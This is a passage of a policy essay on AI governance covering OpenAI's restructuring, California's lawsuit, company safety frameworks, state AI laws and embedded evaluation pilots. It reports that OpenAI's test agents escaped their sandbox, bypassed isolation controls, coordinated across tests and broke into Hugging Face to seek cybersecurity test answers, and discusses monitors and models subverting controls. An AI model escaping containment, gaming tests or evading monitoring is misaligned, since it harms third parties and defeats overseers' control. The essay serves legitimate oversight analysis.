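Since the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, California's best means of enforcement may be the terms on which it agreed not to object to the restructuring. The state relied on OpenAI's information being accurate, and it made its agreement conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. If OpenAI misled the state, the attorney general could argue that the state is no longer bound by that agreement. But a judge would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors have relied on since.

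As with charity law generally, outsiders can do little more than ask the state to act. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". In principle, she or Bonta could intervene if the nonprofit's directors kept OpenAI Group board members who undermined the mission, or if the committee, for commercial reasons, let OpenAI release a dangerous model.

### The Hugging Face incident

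In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's online platform, where people share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's figures, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

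For anyone judging OpenAI's oversight, the weeks before the attack are more important than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline, drawing heavily on what OpenAI has disclosed:

- **May:** A team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate tests communicating with one another, but didn't realise what it meant.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
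- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
- **Mid-July:** Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems wasn't running on these tests.

Few safety issues are clearer than whether to keep testing models that may be escaping. But the rule about considering only the mission applies to directors, and employees seem to have made these decisions. Outsiders don't know whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about any of the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, which is appropriate but comes after the damage.

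The committee's best-known power, halting a release, would not have helped much, because OpenAI hadn't released these models and halting a release doesn't stop a model from causing harm during testing. The committee does oversee safety practices in "model development", so it could probably have ordered a pause in the tests, but only if it knew there was a problem. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the committee had formal authority over the tests, and the staff running them had real authority.

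Not For Private Gain considers the attack foreseeable and avoidable, and doubts that OpenAI was giving the mission priority. In an account published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said it was tightening those controls and adding monitoring, and that its customers' data and services were unaffected.

Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, so the failure may have more to do with how the whole industry tests models than with OpenAI's governance. Still, Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. The nonprofit was also supposed to provide protection that an ordinary company lacks, and there is no sign that it did so here.

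### California sues

Bonta's office announced an investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, the office sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while breaking its internal policies and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua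 reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

The state also says OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes its allegation that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, neither the promise of timely information and regular meetings nor the subpoenas got the state what it wanted.

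California Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. His office argued in its announcement of the case, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the state's unfair-competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI had misled.

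OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the incident that included publishing technical and independent reports. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

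The point about other labs is fair about the accident, but what those labs did doesn't affect whether OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards, as alleged.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This might improve oversight more than several of the 2025 conditions, since the organisations could see problems before they become public. But OpenAI describes the programme as a pilot, and the memorandum does not oblige it to continue.

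### A lawsuit that doesn't need the mission

The title page of California's complaint cites only the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. California could have accused the nonprofit of betraying its charitable mission, or OpenAI of breaking the memorandum, but the complaint's first nine paragraphs mention neither the mission nor the memorandum. The state might still argue that a breach of charity law is an "unlawful" business practice.

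The accountability test suggests that this is because a court applying the Unfair Competition Law can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it did. If the company promised constant oversight and nobody was watching, it would have difficulty defending that promise. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, the state would have to show what directors had in mind, and they may not have made any decision about these tests. The Unfair Competition Law also imposes a penalty for each violation, and the memorandum does not.

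Neither law requires a defendant to have a mission, so California could bring much the same case against a company without one. Federal regulators have taken a similar approach. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an investigation under consumer protection law. Both companies received the demand despite their different structures.

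The complaint doesn't show that California considers the memorandum useless. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for the state, isn't among the lawyers named on the complaint, so a different team may have used the laws it knows best. The office may also be saving the memorandum for later while it looks for evidence about the directors. But Bonta, one of only two officials who can enforce OpenAI's duty to put its mission first on safety, began with laws that apply to any business when he sued over safety.

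### Were the checkable conditions met more reliably?

A year's evidence suggests that they were, although for many conditions outsiders have very little to go on.

| Condition | Checkable or open-ended? | Record so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both entities have the same mission | Checkable by anyone | Met |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Open-ended | In doubt since the Hugging Face incident |
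| The committee can halt releases | Checkable, though its judgment is not | Two formal requests for delay, dates unknown |
| The committee has an approval right | Checkable by the state, which gets the contract | Terms not public |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit | Checkable by anyone | Met six weeks early |
| Most directors are independent | Open-ended, since the board decides who qualifies | Disputed |
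| The nonprofit gets the resources it reasonably needs | Open-ended | Disputed |
| OpenAI publishes a report every year | Publication is checkable, the content is open-ended | None by early September 2026 |
| OpenAI meets regulators regularly | Checkable by the state | Not public |
| The state gets 21 days' notice of key changes | Checkable by the state | No known occasion for it |

Not For Private Gain graded all 20 conditions in September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance with another eight. It identified possible breaches of three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit resources, and the requirement for independent directors. Those three are open-ended, as is the promise to reduce risks to teenagers, which it rated as partly met. Four of the five conditions it rated OpenAI compliant on concern facts anyone can look up, such as where OpenAI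 has its headquarters and whether its Charter is still online.

Critics can always question whether OpenAI has met a vague duty but can't question its address, so some of the gap between the conditions the graders passed and those they doubted reflects what outsiders can prove rather than how OpenAI behaved. This is a better reason for caution than the graders' being campaigners who opposed the restructuring, because their leanings don't explain why they passed some conditions and doubted others. Not For Private Gain also mostly had no way to check the eight conditions it presumed OpenAI had met.

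The checkable conditions were also easy for OpenAI to meet. It already had its headquarters in San Francisco, a Charter on its website and a safety committee, so it could comply with several of them without changing anything. The clearest exception is the second nonprofit-only director, because OpenAI had to find someone new by a fixed date. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. The memorandum required an appointment by late October anyway, but it didn't require OpenAI to choose someone who had spent years working on AI safety.

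## Are safety frameworks easier to enforce than missions?

The conditions set by the attorneys general gave a committee power over safety at OpenAI, but they don't specify how dangerous a model must be before anyone has to act. OpenAI and Anthropic each address this in a safety framework with thresholds, tests and named decision-makers. These frameworks should therefore do much better on the accountability test than a promise to benefit humanity. Since January 2026, California has also required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

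### From a broad aim to a decision

A safety framework identifies a capability that could cause a catastrophe, such as hacking. It specifies a threshold for that capability, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards such a model needs, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, including one for AI that automates research.

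The table takes one threshold from each company. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

| Step | OpenAI: "High" capability in cybersecurity | Anthropic: automated AI research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Models could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |
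| Evaluation | Automated tests with scores set in advance, plus deeper expert testing if the company's safety advisers want it | No fixed test. Staff weigh the evidence and publish a risk report every three to six months |
| Safeguards | Strong security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Logs of all critical development work, security research, tests of the model's behaviour, and an outside review |
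| Decision-maker | The chief executive or someone he designates, though the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy |

OpenAI's safety framework still relies on judgment at every step. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its tests in advance but treats them as "indicative", and it decides by "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model over the threshold can go ahead once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

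The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation. But the chief executive or his designee appoints the group's members and can decide without it, so the group cannot block a decision by stalling.

Anthropic's threshold requires judgment, although its numbers make it look more precise. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would produce two years' gains in one, or 81-fold. Anthropic must also find it "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, and it can count a doubling that it only expects.

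Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI progress keeps its usual pace but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason was that the trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The choice is defensible, but it means AI could do a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

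In the earlier example of a company deciding when to release a model, a minimum safety score of 7 ruled out immediate release. The frameworks resemble that rule, but instead of a number, OpenAI uses the word "sufficiently" and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument", and each company judges whether it has met its own standard.

Both companies can also take their rivals into account. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Outsiders could easily check for the announcement. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

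### How twelve frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores.

| Area | What the criteria look for | Median score | Score for combining every company's best practices |
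| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | A search for known and unknown dangers, and an account of how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | A stated limit on acceptable risk, with measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Safeguards specified in advance, with checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Clear decision-makers, independent oversight and openness | 20% | 75% |

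Anthropic scored highest, with 34% overall, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. That is the average of the four figures in the last column, so the four areas seem to carry equal weight.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies learn than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

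The graders acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that they graded whether commitments were present, not how good they were. They also graded documents rather than behaviour, so a company could raise its score by promising more without acting on it, while a careful company that wrote little down would score poorly. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, was also the lead author of the standard they used.

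Another objection to the choice of standard is that nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods. But at least one AI company had already committed to each practice behind the 54% score, which largely answers this objection. Anthropic's 34% is now out of date because the company rewrote its policy two months later.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. In its best-known commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, the company said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

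Some of the policy's smaller promises were precise enough for Anthropic to tell when it had broken them. In a review of the first year, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of past versions, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had run some tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic then relaxed the deadline it had missed by extending the interval between tests to six months, though it gave a sensible reason, which was that rushing made the tests worse.

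On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed the promise to pause. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic's old policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If it stopped and others carried on, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

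So Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has kept a promise to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
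- **Everyone else is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It will delay as needed until it matches their protections.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with even one careless company, which is probably the situation people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

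Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

The timing also deserves criticism. Competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause whatever rivals do is only needed when rivals don't pause. Anthropic removed the promise before that situation arose, so it never served its purpose.

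On the other hand, a company that is unwilling to pause can also avoid it by deciding that its model hasn't reached the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Dropping the promise openly was more honest than keeping it and relying on those assessments.

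Anthropic also added some duties that are easier to check. It must publish its risk reports on a schedule, share unredacted versions with at least 200 employees, and hire an outside organisation about once a year to review whether it followed its procedures. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, such a review is required only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information.

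Under the current policy, the board approves changes in consultation with the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic calls the policy "voluntary", and nobody outside the company has a say in rewriting it.

### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The attorney general enforces the law. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

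New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In New York, too, the attorney general can take a developer to court.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

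Unlike voluntary frameworks, these laws give someone the authority to enforce them and set a penalty for violations. But in California the company still writes most of the standard. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that dislikes a promise can change its plan, as long as it does so before breaking the promise.

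The Illinois audits could help with the accountability test's question about information, because an outside auditor will regularly examine what the company did. The auditor can establish whether a developer ran a test before a release or whether the right person signed the decision. It is harder to audit whether the remaining risk was "sufficiently" small, because the auditor would have to supply the missing number.

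The fines are also small. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million roughly every 12 minutes. A finding that a company broke a safety law would probably hurt its reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances. A court could count many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

The European Union is more specific about what a safety framework should contain. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

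OpenAI seems willing to accept the state laws. In June 2026 it proposed a federal system that would codify recent and pending ones, including those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required at that level.

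OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work for long periods without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

The dispute depends on where a few words appear in OpenAI's table of thresholds. One column describes the risk from each capability, and the next lists the safeguards. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column and helps explain how a model could escape the company's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy.

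The Midas Project therefore has the better reading of the table. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, also said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. But the requirement covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the public release alone wouldn't prove a breach. Proving one would require knowing how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

OpenAI's reply also has more support in the framework than the table suggests. An appendix lists several ways to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, one of which is to show that it can't carry out tasks autonomously. So OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that it had met it, but it argued instead that the requirement didn't apply.

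Either way, the evidence about autonomy matters, but it was indirect. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Seven months later, Not For Private Gain still said only that "some have claimed" a violation. No fine or ruling has become public.

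Even so, the complaint got further than any complaint could have under OpenAI's mission, which says only that AGI should benefit "all of humanity". Outsiders identified a specific sentence, model and date, and OpenAI had to explain what its own text meant.

### Do enforceable promises become narrower?

If a state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for leaving it out, the company has a reason to promise less. Multitask theory predicts a similar response from workers who face a penalty on one part of their job. OpenAI is a good test case because it now has one framework for its own purposes and another for regulators.

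OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53. The document also summarises the framework that the European code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the "foundation" of its approach and included practices that go beyond legal requirements.

Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one and lists four main differences. The two texts support some of these claims better than others.

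| What the critics say is missing or weaker | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Are they right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping development at the most dangerous level | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No such clause, though the model can't be deployed if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Yes |
| Working with outside testers | OpenAI "will work with third-parties", but only if it thinks deeper testing is warranted and "when available and feasible" | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" | Partly. The older promise was already weak |
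| Giving the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for findings | The group approves threat models and assesses thresholds and safeguards | The group's recommendations inform decisions, and a reference sends readers to the older framework for details | Partly |
| Covering models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers released models and "in some cases" internal ones | Yes |

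The first and last differences matter most. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased and under test, and a framework that mostly covers released models is least useful for such cases. The clause about internal models covers risks from getting around oversight, which arguably fits that incident, but the phrase "in some cases" lets OpenAI decide which cases qualify.

The newer framework is broader in other ways. It applies to much less severe harm, starting above 50 deaths or $1 billion, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. OpenAI must also publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days, and reassess the framework at least once a year.

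Some of this broader coverage has little substance. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it, and most of its levels for loss of control are exploratory too. But the lower figures for harm match California's definition of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier, so it seems unlikely that the company would have made these changes without the law.

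The prediction is about half right. OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are narrower where the company could choose what to include, but wider where governments specified the contents. This is a reason for laws to prescribe more of a framework, although particular tests written into a statute would soon be out of date.

Anthropic divides its promises in a similar way and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. This doesn't prove that fear of fines made either company cut anything. Anthropic blamed competition for the end of its pause, and it had already narrowed some commitments before SB 53 took effect. In May 2025, for example, it changed its security standard to exclude theft by more kinds of insiders.

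A promise without legal force can still affect what a company does. OpenAI's rule about halting development faced its first real test in August 2026, when the company decided that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused some training and testing, according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no safeguards for Critical models. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Ten days later, it restarted its largest training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

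Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising those protections when it should have had standards ready. OpenAI can answer that the rule only required it to halt until it had "specified" suitable safeguards, and that it did so. The rule doesn't require OpenAI to put the safeguards in the framework first, or let anyone else decide whether they are good enough. Even a company acting in good faith can easily comply with a halt that ends once it is satisfied with its own safeguards.

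The Preparedness Framework still carried its April 2025 date when Not For Private Gain reviewed it that September, and there is no sign that OpenAI has updated it since or that it has revised the Frontier Governance Framework. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. The company said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". If OpenAI puts those rules only in its voluntary document, California's attorney general may need some other law to enforce them, such as the unfair competition law the office used in November.

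## What would a more operational mission say?

An operational term names a decision, a test, who applies the test and what follows from the result. "Benefits all of humanity" names none of these. A mission that contained operational terms could do better than the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which name decisions and tests but let each company judge whether it has passed and rewrite the test.

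Someone drafting a more operational mission has ten main choices, and each repairs a particular part of the accountability test.

| Drafting choice | Example | Question it helps to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define key words | "Safe" means passing a stated set of tests | Is there a standard? |
| Rank the goals | Safety comes before revenue | Is there a standard? |
| Set minimums | No release below a stated score, whatever the benefits | Is there a standard? |
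| Name the decisions covered | Releases and large training runs | Is there a standard? |
| Place the burden of proof | The company must show that a model is safe | Who has the information? |
| Require written reasons | The board publishes its reasons within 30 days | Who has the information? |
| Name an outside assessor | An independent laboratory runs the tests | Who has the information? |
| Give someone standing | The attorney general can sue | Who can enforce it? |
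| Attach a consequence | The release stops | What follows a breach? |
| Restrict amendment | An outsider must agree to any loosening | All four, since it keeps the other answers in place |

### Writing a standard

Michael Dorff and Tyler Whitmer, who both signed the 2025 open letter about OpenAI, proposed in Tech Policy Press defining "safe" and "benefit" in the charter of OpenAI's public benefit corporation. The charter is a public filing, so they expected the definitions to last and to give other companies and regulators a template. They didn't supply the definitions, which is the hard part. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls for goals that are "specific, time-bound, and quantifiable". A promise to halve the price of a company's cheapest model by 2028 would meet all three requirements, but it wouldn't help a court decide whether the model was safe.

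Dorff and Whitmer also wanted the charter to rank the mission above profit, because otherwise even directors appointed by a nonprofit could choose profit. OpenAI's old structure included such a ranking, which *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss 2026) describes as "a legal framework requiring managers to prioritize safety over profits". A ranking settles conflicts between the mission and profit, but not conflicts within the mission, such as whether to release a useful but dangerous model now or withhold it.

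A minimum can settle some of those, as the minimum safety score did in the earlier example with three release options. The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, recommends in *Shared Code* that AI companies identify "a clear set of non-negotiable values" and protect them. But a value such as fairness is too broad to work as a minimum, unlike a test result.

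A more operational mission would name the decisions it covers, which is easy to forget. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, although most people think of release as the dangerous moment. A misaligned model could, for instance, interfere with the training of its successor. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that tests just before release could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA argues more generally, in a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

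### A promise with numbers in it

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is an early proposal for a carefully drafted numerical promise. It suggests that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. The share each company donates would depend on the ratio of its profits to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

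| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part the company donates |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). The total is $488.12 billion, or a little under 10% of its profit.

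Several details of this design avoid problems that OpenAI's abandoned profit cap had. The threshold moves with the world economy, so inflation and growth don't make it outdated, which critics often raise as a problem with precise terms. A company bound by the rule keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it always gains by earning more and has less reason to evade the rule. Small payments also come due long before enormous ones, so outsiders can see whether the company honours its promise while doing so is still cheap.

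Signing early is also cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that for a company with a 1% chance of making those profits, the promise would have an expected present cost of about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

A company that promises to give away a measurable amount of money might escape through loopholes or clever accounting, as proponents of such promises concede. The promise also specifies only how much the company gives. Whoever distributes the money would still have to decide what promotes the common good, which can't be measured. And a company could keep the promise perfectly while releasing dangerous models.

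### Who has to prove what

When testers can't tell whether a new model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, the burden of proof decides whether the company can release it. On the same evidence, the company can go ahead if critics have to prove the model is dangerous, but must wait if it has to prove the model is safe. The company holds nearly all the evidence, and it has much more reason to produce it when withholding it would delay the release.

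A more operational mission would state what the company is trying to prove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims. An assessor can test a claim that no model has tried to evade monitoring during internal use, but not a claim that the company takes safety seriously.

Written reasons give outsiders something to check later. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the annual mission report that OpenAI owes the public:

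1. What OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision
2. When and how the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has used its authority
3. What money, staff and technology the committee has
4. How the committee learned about safety incidents, and what it did
5. How directors who sit on both boards handle their conflicting duties, and whether the nonprofit has its own lawyers
6. Whether OpenAI still promises to help a careful rival that is close to AGI, and how it would do so
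7. Whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner
8. How the board decides which directors are independent

OpenAI could answer most of these questions from its own files. None requires it to show that humanity is better off, which is sensible because no reader could check the answer. Not For Private Gain asks for specific numbers on the committee's resources so that people can compare one year with the next. Without such detail, a company can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a few pages of generalities.

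### Assessors inside OpenAI

Reasons are only as good as the facts behind them, and an outside assessor can check those facts. OpenAI's pilot of November 2026 gives an idea of what a company will agree to voluntarily. OpenAI chose four organisations, and each has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.
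- **METR**, which measures what AI models can do, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to.
- **Transluce** will review the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

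Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in the most detail. OpenAI has to let Transluce's staff use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to redact non-public information, though Transluce controls the rest of its report and may tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee.

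That last term may be the most valuable, because it will give the committee a rare account of OpenAI's models from people OpenAI doesn't employ. The public will learn less, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The pilot makes a good deal more information available, but Transluce's published terms don't oblige OpenAI to delay a release, stop a training run or change a safeguard because of what the assessors find. Apollo Research warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

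Critics have focused on how much access evaluators get. Sam Altman promised in September that they would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI chose to run the pilot but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

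Apollo Research's new terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are still better than what came before. They let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends going much further, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Assessors on a six-week visit can judge whether a company's tests are any good, but they can't tell whether the company keeps using them after they leave.

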